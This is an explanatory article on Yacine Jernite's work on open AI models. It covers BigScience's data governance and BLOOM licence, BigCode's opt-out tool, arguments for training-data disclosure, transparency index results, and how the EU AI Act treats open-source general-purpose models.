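# Yacine Jernite on open AI models, documentation and the EU AI Act

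## Who Yacine Jernite is and how BigScience governed its training data

Yacine Jernite is a machine learning researcher who heads the Machine Learning and Society team at Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Jernite, whose own biographies use "they", works on the rules for AI systems: who may collect the text that a language model learns from, what developers should disclose about it, and how European law should treat models that anyone can download. According to the biography on the American Civil Liberties Union's page *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*, they earned a doctorate at New York University between 2012 and 2018, working on language modelling and medical applications. They then spent two years at Facebook AI Research in New York, working on automatic summarisation and question answering. At Hugging Face they coordinated the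 data work of BigScience, the project that built the language model BLOOM, and most of their later arguments about openness build on that experience.

Hugging Face is roughly the GitHub of AI. Researchers and companies upload models and datasets to its site, and others download them, mostly for free. By June 2025 the site held about 1.8 million models. The company makes money mainly by selling subscriptions to organisations that want private storage and access controls, and by renting out computing power to run the models. It therefore profits when more people publish and use open models, so critics can easily object that its policy views serve its business.

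A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly during training to predict the next piece of text in a large collection called the training data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through a product or a paid interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if its developer discloses nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its code and either its training data or enough detail to rebuild it. A researcher who has only the weights can test how a model behaves but cannot look up whether its training data included a particular novel or someone's forum posts.

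### BigScience, ROOTS and BLOOM

When BigScience began in 2021, a few well-funded companies trained nearly all of the largest language models, mostly on English text, and most of these companies kept their models closed. In *BigScience*, a retrospective that Jernite co-wrote, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) trace the project to talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two French public bodies that build and operate the supercomputer Jean Zay. A grant of computing time on Jean Zay made it possible to train a model as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 outside a company. The workshop opened in May 2021 and held its closing event a year later. More than 1,200 people registered and could join any of 30 working groups, on subjects from engineering to law, but Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the released results from only 365 people.

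The resulting model, BLOOM, has 176 billion weights. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors. BigScience released the model in July 2022.

BLOOM was trained on ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 languages, 13 of them programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2022), by Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, with Jernite as last author, divides the corpus into two parts. Community groups chose and documented the sources that make up 62% of the text. The other 38% comes from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages based on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

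To find sources for the larger part, BigScience ran hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and Machine Learning Tokyo. Participants entered 252 sources in a shared catalogue. They also proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical range, and the project extracted the pages of the chosen sites from Common Crawl's archive. The 62% therefore includes crawled text, and it doesn't measure how much text was used with its writers' agreement. Choosing sites by name was more selective than taking whatever a crawler finds, but it gave the writers on those sites no more say in the use of their text.

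Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for adding OSCAR. Earlier models had relied heavily on web crawls, so leaving out crawled text would have made comparisons with BLOOM unreliable, and the project was about a third short of the text it needed to make good use of its computing time. Fluent speakers set the thresholds for filtering out spam and machine-generated pages in each language, and automatic pattern-matching masked items such as email addresses and phone numbers. In the appendix to the later version of the paper, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), they concede that this removal of personal data was "far from exhaustive". They add that the nature of crawled text makes it nearly impossible to identify its writers and ask for their consent.

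Participation also left the languages unevenly represented. English makes up 30% of the corpus and simplified Chinese 16%, while the 22 languages of sub-Saharan Africa together make up 0.4 gigabytes, or about 0.025%. The hackathons could find and document only what existed online, which was very little for many languages.

### The 2022 proposal for governing data

While some working groups gathered text, another tried to design an institution to look after it. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting design. Jernite is the first of the paper's 21 authors.

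Jernite and colleagues argue that a general-purpose language model needs text from many sources, whose owners and subjects live under different laws, but existing ways of managing datasets give those people almost no part in decisions. Central archives keep stable copies that researchers can rely on, but the archive alone decides how to share them. Public repositories leave each uploader to judge whether publishing a dataset is legal, which uploaders often lack the expertise to do. Jernite and colleagues name Hugging Face's own dataset platform as an example and conclude that such repositories are "structurally unable" to provide the oversight they want. Projects that rebuild and publish unreleased corpora serve other researchers well, but nobody can remove a person's details from a dataset once it is on thousands of hard drives, and unredacted copies may circulate for years. They find the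 closest existing approach at Wikimedia, where volunteer editors write and revise the rules for shared content.

Their alternative is data governance, meaning rules and roles for handling data from collection to withdrawal. It divides the work among six kinds of actor, and one organisation can fill several roles.

| Role | Who might fill it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-holders | People who wrote a text or appear in it; publishers | Decide whether to share their data and for what |
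| Providers | Newspapers, archives, research groups | Bring data in and set conditions, as far as their own rights allow |
| Hosts | Institutions near the providers, in many regions | Hold, process and serve the data; carry out removals |
| Modelers | Researchers and developers who train models | Request access and keep to the terms |
| Data Stewardship Organization | Representatives of all the other roles | Supply template licences, shared tools and a place for discussion |
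| Helpers | Lawyers, legal scholars, advocacy groups | Check decisions against local law and the interests of affected people |

The structure relies on contracts between providers and hosts, and between hosts and modelers. Each party must pass on the restrictions it has accepted, which Jernite and colleagues call "contractual flow-down". The Data Stewardship Organization signs none of these contracts, but it offers standard licences to providers who cannot afford a lawyer, and it classifies the licences in use so that hosts can combine data that arrives under different terms. Communities with their own terms, such as a Māori data sovereignty licence, can keep them.

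Suppose someone finds a post containing their home address in a dataset and asks the host to remove it. Ideally the host is in their country, so both are under the same law and agree on what counts as a legitimate request. If the host has no procedure for such requests, the Data Stewardship Organization supplies a default one. The host accepts the request, finds the post and deletes it. Modelers who use the data have signed a promise not to pass copies on, and may also have agreed to fetch a fresh version at fixed intervals. If they have, the post disappears from their copies at the next refresh.

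All of this depends on the host never having published the data for free download, as Jernite and colleagues say. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a fully open model. A permanent public copy would help anyone who wants to check or rebuild a model's training data, but it would also keep any address that someone later wanted removed. The proposal favours the people in the data by letting outsiders examine it only under contract.

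There is a larger gap once the data has been used to train a model. Jernite and colleagues know that users can sometimes extract personal details from trained models, and they ask hosts to reduce the risk of memorisation when sharing data. But under the template agreement between providers and hosts in the appendix, models that have already been trained can stay as they are. When the agreement ends, both sides must stop using the data within 14 days and delete it, but this "does not affect already completed or created Derived Work", a term broad enough to cover any model trained in the meantime. The template also has two terms that are hard to reconcile, since it grants the host an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence but lets either party leave on 60 days' notice. It is a first draft, numbered 0.1, and would have needed work before a cautious publisher signed it.

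### What BigScience carried out

Nobody built the Data Stewardship Organization. Le Scao and colleagues write that the project had too little time to set up an international body before training started, and that they drew on the plan in three narrower ways.

They asked some providers for permission, and name two of them, the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large corpus of scientific papers, and the French newspaper *Le Monde*. They also kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing so that they could trace each piece of text and treat each source differently. After considering licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians, the project judged that it could distribute 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS. Downloaders first had to commit to BigScience's ethical charter. Researchers with a relevant project could apply for access to the rest through a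 form, and everyone else could get a partial view of it through online tools for inspecting the corpus.

That is less than half of the datasets by number, though the number is a poor guide to how much of the text they hold. Still, the release follows the proposal's logic more closely than a single public download would have, because the treatment of each source depended on its terms. But it did not distribute power as the proposal had intended. The data sat on one platform, owned by the company that had started the project, instead of with hosts around the world, and no independent organisation stood behind the removal procedure. Most people whose writing is in ROOTS never learned that it was there, so they could not object.

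Akiki and colleagues attribute much of this to limited time and money. The computing grant set the deadline for the corpus. The groups should have settled governance first, then searched for sources, then processed the data, but they had to do much of this work in parallel, "with more or less success". BigScience also never became a legal entity. This made it easier for volunteers to join, particularly those in industry who would otherwise have needed their employers' approval, but it meant BigScience could not raise funds, pay contributors or buy licences to text. It had no budget for the "just rewards" that the 2022 proposal lists among its values, which would give individuals and communities a share of what others earn from their language and data.

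The retrospective also acknowledges that the project depended on Hugging Face. Participants made decisions by consensus, and when that was too slow to meet a deadline, the company often assigned its own resources to the problem. Akiki and colleagues call it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without those resources. In a closing survey, which only 24 people answered, participants viewed the project favorably, with complaints about poor communication between groups and the dominance of English. BigScience is good evidence that a large public collaboration can train a model and document its data in unusual detail, but much weaker evidence that the project's governance structure would work, because the central parts of that structure have never been tried.

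### A licence with forbidden uses

BigScience licensed the code for its finished model, BLOOM, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. It wrote a new licence for the weights, the Responsible AI License (RAIL). In its preamble, BigScience (2022) describes the aim as a balance between open access and responsible use.

The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute BLOOM free of charge, including commercially, except for 13 banned uses. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, reproduces the full list in its entry *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*. The banned uses include breaking the law, harming minors, harassing people and spreading falsehoods to hurt someone. The list also bans some ordinary business and government uses, such as giving medical advice, making fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, and producing information for law enforcement,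 immigration or asylum procedures. Under the flow-down principle, whoever passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user. This duty also covers new models trained on BLOOM's output to behave like it.

In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain why the project chose this form. They first discussed a non-commercial licence, but gave it up because they could not settle what counts as commercial use, and because whether a use was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than its other features. A university, for example, can build a harmful profiling tool. They drew the forbidden uses from BLOOM's model card (a structured description of the model and its limits), participants' views and the draft EU AI Act.

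The reasoning against a non-commercial licence is convincing, but enforcing the licence BigScience chose looks difficult. Jernite, posting as yjernite, opened a public thread for comments, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. An early reply raised a "serious concern" about the clause that forbids publishing the model's text in any context without stating that a machine wrote it. Even someone who wanted to comply might struggle to do so in every message and draft. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell asks who could sue someone for violating the next version of the licence. By default, it is the owner of the intellectual property. If one company improves a BigScience model and a third party abuses the improved version, it is unclear whether the original developers have standing to sue. BLOOM's licence makes this harder because it names "the participants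 of BigScience" as the licensor, and they were a loose group of volunteers with no legal entity to sue on their behalf.

The restrictions also confused people about whether BLOOM was open. BigScience had to assure users that they could redistribute the model, and it put "open" in the name of a general-purpose successor, the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, to make this clear. ScanCode LicenseDB classifies the original licence as "Proprietary Free" because open-source licences, as usually defined, do not restrict fields of use. This classification matters for how the EU AI Act would treat such a model. By June 2025, about 77,000 models on Hugging Face carried a RAIL-family licence, compared with 288,000 under Apache 2.0.

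### What BigCode took over

BigCode, a follow-up that Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow from 2022, applied the same ideas to models that write code. The project limited its dataset, The Stack, to source code from public GitHub repositories under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. This gave BigCode a stronger legal basis for using its data than BigScience had for crawled web pages, although programmers who chose those licences years earlier were unlikely to have had language models in mind.

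BigCode also implemented the removal procedure through a search tool called "Am I in The Stack", which lets developers enter their GitHub username, see which of their repositories are in the dataset and ask for their removal. The maintainers leave those repositories out of later versions, and the terms of access require everyone who has downloaded The Stack to update to the current one. This applies the refresh clause of the 2022 proposal to a dataset that thousands of people can obtain. The procedure works because code on GitHub is linked to a username, whereas forum posts in a web crawl usually have no similar identifier that their writers could use to find them.

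BigCode also paid more attention to personal data than BigScience had. BigScience had matched fixed patterns in the crawled part of ROOTS, while BigCode paid people to mark names, email addresses, passwords and access keys in samples of code. It trained a model on their annotations and used it to mask such items before training StarCoder, the code model it released in 2023. BigCode revised the licence again for StarCoder, and the OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) lists commercial companies' concerns among the reasons.

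BigCode built an opt-out, which is weaker than the consent that Jernite and colleagues had listed among their values in 2022. Developers have to hear of the dataset, look themselves up and object, and if they do nothing, their code stays in. An objection that arrives after training changes the next version of The Stack but does not change the existing StarCoder weights.

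## Openness and documentation as means of accountability

Like BigCode's opt-out, most rights over training data help only people who know they are affected. Jernite made this argument in *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 Hugging Face policy memo that they alone signed. They wanted the law to require developers to publish a minimum of information about their training data, even if the data itself stays private.

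### The case for a public minimum

Jernite calls AI systems "first and foremost a representation of their training datasets" and infers that nobody can govern a model well without knowing what is in its data. That description was a reasonable simplification in 2023, when most of a language model's data came from the web. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that developers have since shifted attention to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Developers also train on conversations with users, work they commission and text generated by other models. A list of crawled websites would explain less about a model from 2026 than it did about BLOOM, so a useful minimum of documentation has to cover these newer sources too.

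Jernite then argues that people cannot use their legal rights over data without knowing what a developer collected, and gives four examples that also serve as tests of whether a disclosure is sufficient. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask a developer to delete their personal details. Removing such details from a trained model was an unsolved research problem in 2023, so Jernite considered it more reliable to delete them from the dataset, which protects people in future models. Under EU copyright law, developers may mine publicly accessible works unless the owner has objected in a machine-readable form. If owners cannot see whether developers respect these objections, they have little reason to invest in making them.

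The tests for bias and benchmark contamination matter to people who rely on a model, whether or not it was trained on their data. Someone who accuses a developer of carelessly building a discriminatory model has to examine the developer's choices, starting with the selection of data. Anyone comparing models needs to know whether the test questions were in the training data, because a model can score well on questions it has already seen without being good at the task. Each new benchmark needs a new check, so one statement from the developer at release is not enough.

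For the bias test, Jernite relied on the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 but which never became law. It would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and formally withdrew the proposal, with a notice in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). A companion directive on defective products had become law a year earlier, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes. Laws against discrimination still apply, so the test remains valid. But without the proposed court powers, public documentation is more valuable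 to claimants, and developers have less reason to write it.

Jernite's remaining premise is that developers will not voluntarily disclose enough. Some see the composition of their data as a competitive advantage, some fear lawsuits over uses of uncertain legality, and others would rather spend the time on other work. These choices can make sense for the company, but they leave outsiders to study whatever data more open developers have shared. When the *Washington Post* wanted to show what ChatGPT might have learned from, it analysed C4, a dataset from Google, because OpenAI had not released its training data. Jernite concludes that the law should set a minimum level of disclosure for all developers, and that authorities should clarify how the law treats publicly accessible data so that research groups can share open datasets with less risk. The EU has since set one such minimum in the AI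 Act, which requires a summary of training data.

### What an author could find out

Jernite compares several ways of meeting these tests, most of which don't involve publishing the data. A novelist might suspect that a developer trained a model on her book.

| Means | How it works | What the novelist can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The developer publishes the code that collects and filters the data, as Google first did for C4 | Whether her text turns up in a rebuilt copy, if she can pay for the computing and the raw sources still exist |
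| Hosted dataset | Anyone can download the data, as with The Pile, from the nonprofit EleutherAI | Whether her text is there, and how much of it |
| Gated access | The host gives the data to applicants who meet its conditions, as with ROOTS | The same, if the host accepts her reason for asking |
| Datasheet or dataset card | The developer fills in a standard form on the data's origin, contents, purpose and processing | Whether the data includes books and perhaps which collection, but rarely which titles |
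| Search index | She types a phrase into a website and sees matching snippets, with sensitive details masked | Whether that phrase appears, and in what context |
| Membership test | She submits a passage, and the tool marks the parts that match the data | Whether that passage is there, without seeing anything else |

A datasheet takes the developer relatively little work but gives the novelist the least information. Jernite concedes that a single document can describe only so much of a corpus of millions or even trillions of items. EleutherAI partly solved this by writing a separate datasheet for each major component of The Pile. Naming the sources helps the novelist more than describing them. She learns almost nothing from a datasheet that lists only "books", but if it names a known collection, such as the books3 dataset that Meta used for its first Llama model, she can look for a list of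 its titles.

Search tools and tools that compute statistics on request suit her better because she chooses the question. Hugging Face's Data Measurements Tool, for example, lets users pick words, such as "woman" and "man", and see which other words occur near each of them more often than expected by chance. This helps with the bias test in a way that no fixed table could, because the developer does not have to guess which groups or stereotypes people will ask about.

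A match in a search index is good evidence that her book was in the dataset. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a scanning error may have changed the dataset's copy of the sentence she typed, and because she has to trust that the developer indexed everything it used. A downloadable dataset lets other people check the search, but it makes the removal procedure in the 2022 proposal ineffective. No single means on the list passes all four tests.

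### How much developers disclose

When Jernite wrote the memo, large developers were disclosing less about their training data with each generation of models. Google made the data for T5 fully reproducible in 2019. DeepMind and Google provided datasheets and some statistics for Gopher in 2021 and PaLM in 2022, but Google provided only one sentence for PaLM 2 in 2023. OpenAI also disclosed less from GPT to GPT-4, and Anthropic had published nothing about the training data of its Claude models. Meta described the sources for its first Llama model in some detail, but provided only a paragraph and a page of safety and bias analysis for Llama 2. Smaller groups, such as EleutherAI and the developers of the Falcon models, continued to publish or document their data. These are selected examples, and the memo contains no systematic count.

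The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, comes closer to one. For the third edition, in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth a point. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. It fell partly because the team replaced many indicators and made some harder to satisfy. Companies also cooperated less. 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

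Training data is still one of the subjects companies disclose least about. One of the new indicators, which closely matches Jernite's contamination test, covers whether the developer measures and publishes the overlap between its training data and the benchmarks it reports. No company does this adequately. Two years after the memo, customers were still choosing models partly by scores they could not check.

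IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, computing and other inputs, probably because corporate buyers can ask for this information before they sign a contract. The novelist has no such leverage, which supports Jernite's view that market pressure will not get her this information.

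Developers that released weights did not reliably disclose anything else. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the closed developers' average of about 35. Disclosure had not improved by September 2026, when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. Fully open models are therefore feasible, at least for a group with access to public supercomputers.

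### From available weights to usable access

Hugging Face recommended a broader definition of openness in 2024, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on open-weight models. In a submission that no individual signed, the company proposed judging openness by at least three components: the datasets, the trained model, and the mechanisms for training and deploying it. It cited Jernite's memo on the value of access to data. It also asked developers to publish model cards and said it requires documentation for anything on its platform with more than 10,000 downloads.

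Hugging Face gave several reasons why evaluators also need model weights. Researchers have to run a model on hardware they control to measure its energy use. Tests for memorised text or contaminated benchmarks can require internal numbers that paid interfaces often withhold. Having a copy also makes new tests cheaper to develop, and the company's researchers developed bias tests on open image generators before applying them to commercial ones. A closed developer can change the model behind its interface at any time, so outsiders may be unable to repeat an earlier measurement.

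But people can only do these things if they can run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), which Jernite co-wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and others, addresses this problem. It distinguishes release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people can do anything with it). Access has three axes. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers the interfaces, tools and skills needed to work with a component. Utility covers what people can get out of it, such as the languages a model handles well or how complete its documentation is.

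Their figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, show how much cost can limit access to a model even after its release. The weights are free to download, but running them at reduced precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors. At about $25,000 each, these cost $200,000 before the cost of servers. Running the model at full precision with the longest inputs it accepts takes twelve processors, or about $300,000. Anyone could use Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. A university group without a large computing budget could therefore run more tests on the closed model, though only tests that Anthropic's interface allowed. The equipment for a capable model has since become cheaper, but computing and infrastructure costs were still the most common complaint about open models, at 27%,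 in a developer survey that Mozilla published in 2026.

Solaiman and colleagues list benefits and risks for every variable, since anything that helps a researcher run a model also helps someone who wants to misuse it. They do not say how to weigh the benefits against the risks, and they note that being an author does not imply agreement with the whole paper. This probably made it easier for people with different views of open models to sign it. The framework can be used to find out who can inspect a given model, but it cannot be used to decide whether a developer should release one.

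Use of open models is also concentrated. Avijit Ghosh, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Jernite and Irene Solaiman report in Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) that the 200 most popular models on the platform, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads, while about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since automated systems fetch some small models repeatedly and a single download can serve one person or a million. Still, good documentation for a few hundred models would cover much of what people use.

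It would also help everyone who builds on those models. Developers have adapted Alibaba's Qwen models into more than 113,000 others, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Alibaba scored 26 on the Transparency Index. Someone who adapts a Qwen model can document their own changes carefully and still not know what data the original was trained on.

### Objections

In *Open-Access AI* (2024), Parth Nobel, Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma argue that open weights offer much less accountability than open-source software. A programmer who finds a fault in open-source code can often trace the cause and propose a repair. Someone who notices that a model overuses the word "delve" may suspect that its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but cannot check without the data. Outsiders can adjust the model through further training, but they depend on the original developer for deeper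 repairs, much as customers of a closed model do.

Hugging Face accepts this point in its 2024 definition, which counts the data as part of openness. But its staff do not always follow that definition. The spring 2026 report describes DeepSeek's and Alibaba's releases as open source, though both companies disclose little about their data. The reply succeeds as a defence of fully open models, but there are few of them. Outsiders can find and measure faults in the popular open-weight models more thoroughly than a closed developer would allow, but they will often be unable to explain them.

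Documentation has a weakness, because whoever writes it decides what to leave out. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied Canada's federal AI register, which lists 409 systems and has fields such as purpose, developer and data sources. They found that its entries mostly omit how much discretion officials have, what training they need and how they handle uncertain results. A citizen can see that a system exists without learning how to challenge a decision it influenced. Companies face similar problems when they document their own work. For *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. They found that staff often lack the time and incentives to write good documentation, and that the task fits badly into their daily work.

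Jernite's memo contains a partial answer. With a search index or direct access, outsiders can ask questions that the developer did not think of or preferred to avoid. This works for the contents of a dataset, but it would not have helped with the omissions in the Canadian register, which concern how officials use a finished system. Access also does not give people the power to change what they find. The novelist who finds her book in an index still needs a removal procedure, a regulator or a court.

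Developers can also reasonably object that disclosure invites lawsuits and makes those who describe their data honestly the easiest to sue. Jernite's account of Llama supports this objection, since Meta cut back its description of the model's data after a copyright suit had raised its use of books3. But secrecy doesn't fully protect developers. Anthropic had published nothing about Claude's data by the time of the memo, and in 2025 it settled the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. Solaiman and colleagues list court discovery as one way to get access to training data, though it is slow and too expensive for most authors to pay for alone.

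A legal minimum for disclosure would address the complaint about unfairness, because developers could no longer gain an advantage by staying silent while their rivals disclosed. It would not reduce the number of lawsuits, and would probably increase it. Jernite's other proposal, clearer guidance on which uses of public data are lawful, would protect developers who follow that guidance, and matters most to nonprofits that cannot afford a long court case. It would not protect a developer that knowingly trained on pirated books, which would still have a strong reason to keep its description of the data vague. A public minimum therefore needs someone with the authority to compare the description with the data.

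## Open-source models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, gives the European Commission part of that authority. It requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that performs many tasks and can be built into many products, to publish a summary of its training data. It exempts providers of open-source models from several other duties. Hugging Face asked for lighter duties while lawmakers were drafting the Act. Jernite presented that position to the press and later helped explain the law to developers.

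### The 2023 coalition paper

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI by its use. Most duties applied to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and a model was covered only once someone had built it into such a system. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament then each added duties for the models themselves. In July 2023, during the final negotiations, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Open Future and LAION (a nonprofit that releases datasets for training image models) responded with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. GitHub, in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023), warned that the Act might regulate upstream projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems".

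Open-source developers usually publish a component without knowing which products will include it. The company that builds the product knows its purpose, can test it in use and earns money from it, so the coalition wanted that company to bear most of the duties. Parliament had largely accepted this for open components, but one sentence in its text excluded "foundation models" from the exemption. This was roughly the category the final Act calls general-purpose models.

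The coalition gave practical examples of requirements that open-source developers would struggle to meet. Parliament wanted a quality management system, which presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law. It wanted developers to log energy use, but volunteer projects usually train on computers that someone else runs. It also wanted them to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers with no legal entity to keep the records. These points are persuasive because some groups could not have met the requirements at all. The coalition's objection to independent audits is weaker. It argued that outside experts can already examine open models, but access doesn't guarantee that any of them will.

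A more basic objection came from an AI expert quoted in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (Morrison, 2023), who called open source incompatible with safe deployment because nobody can easily take responsibility for misuse. Moving duties to the company that builds a product is a good answer when there is such a company, but it does not help when someone downloads the weights and misuses them privately.

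Organisations rather than individuals signed the paper, so Jernite was speaking for a company position. Jernite told VentureBeat, in *Hugging Face, GitHub and more unite to defend open source*, that "openness by itself does not guarantee responsible development". Jernite's view is that open developers should have to meet requirements, but not ones that make open development impossible.

| What the coalition asked for | What the final Act contains |
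|---|---|
| A clear definition of "AI components" | No binding definition, though an explanatory recital says the term covers software, data and models |
| Assurance that developing open components and sharing them in public repositories does not trigger the Act | Exemptions for many open-source systems, but only a partial one for general-purpose models |
| An AI Office that coordinates regulators and works with open developers | An AI Office inside the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models |
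| A research exception that permits limited testing in real-world conditions | A research exception that leaves out such testing, and a separate procedure for testing some high-risk systems |
| Duties for foundation models in proportion to their use and scale | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, fewer for open ones and more for the most capable |

The fifth request mattered most, and lawmakers largely granted it. It is hard to tell how much the coalition contributed, since the French, German and Italian governments also pressed for lighter rules on foundation models later that year. The final Act goes further than the coalition had requested on one point, by excusing most open-source models from technical documentation. The coalition's paper had accepted both documentation and risk assessment as baseline duties for every foundation model on the market.

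### Which models and developers the Act covers

Jernite is one of six authors of Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide written with staff of the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation. The authors speak for themselves, not for their employers. They rely on the Act and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), these guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

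Under the guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. A model trained only to transcribe speech does not count, even if its training took ten times as many operations. Some fairly small models exceed the threshold. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has only 3 billion weights, but the company trained it on about 11 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so SmolLM3 needed about 2 × 10^23 operations.

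The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk, its term for the risk of large-scale harm tied to such capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission, but can present evidence that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its benchmark results and how widely people in the EU use it.

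The duties apply only to a provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Supplying a model for free can still count as commercial. The Hugging Face guide cites a related law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which suggests that publishing open-source software without earning money from it usually isn't commercial, but the guide says regulators will probably decide case by case. A nonprofit with a corporate sponsor therefore can't be sure whether the duties apply to it.

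The Act excludes models built for research, but the guide describes this exclusion a little more broadly than the law does. The guide applies it to development "primarily aimed" at releasing a scientific artifact, while Article 2(6) covers only models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of research. A university that releases a model for both research and business use should not rely on the guide's wording.

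Someone who adapts an existing model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original developer has not disclosed that figure, the adapter uses a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. Typical fine-tuning takes far less. Most people who have adapted Qwen models therefore avoid a provider's obligations, but this also means that these rules do not require them to document their changes. Adapters who do become providers have to document only their own changes and data.

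### What the exemption covers

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider has to meet three conditions:

- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.
- The provider must not charge for the model or otherwise earn money from it, for example by requiring users to buy support, watch advertisements or hand over personal data.

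Article 53(2) of the Act contains only the first two. The third comes from a recital and the guidelines, so a court could read it differently.

A provider who qualifies does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. Qualifying providers outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. The provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting website owners' objections to text mining, and must publish the training data summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

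The summary covers every stage of training, including later stages that Jernite had little reason to discuss in his 2023 memo. Under the Commission's template, providers name the public datasets they used, describe private ones in general terms and say little about licensed data. For text they crawled themselves, they list the largest websites, normally the top 10% by volume. The novelist who suspects that a developer used her book could learn that it used a known collection of books, or a site that hosts pirated ones, but she would rarely see individual titles. The summary therefore gives her about as much information as a good datasheet, and much less than the search index that Jernite had also described.

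### BLOOM as a test case

BigScience used about 3.9 × 10^23 operations to train BLOOM (6 × 176 billion weights × 366 billion tokens). That is nearly four times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about one twenty-fifth of the threshold for systemic risk.

BigScience was a research project, so it has a good claim to the research exclusion. It also released BLOOM three years before these duties began, and any provider of a model released before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. A company that released the same model commercially today, free of charge and under the same licence, would be a provider and would need the copyright policy and the summary. Whether it had further duties would depend on the licence's 13 forbidden uses.

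Under the guidelines, a licence with usage restrictions does not count as free and open-source, but specific and proportionate restrictions are allowed in areas where the licensor sees a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The ban on fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights probably meets this test, and the ban on producing information for asylum procedures might too. A blanket ban on medical advice is harder to defend as proportionate, and the clause requiring users to disclose machine-written text in any context would be harder still. The company could lose the exemption if a single restriction went too far, so a cautious lawyer would assume that BLOOM doesn't qualify.

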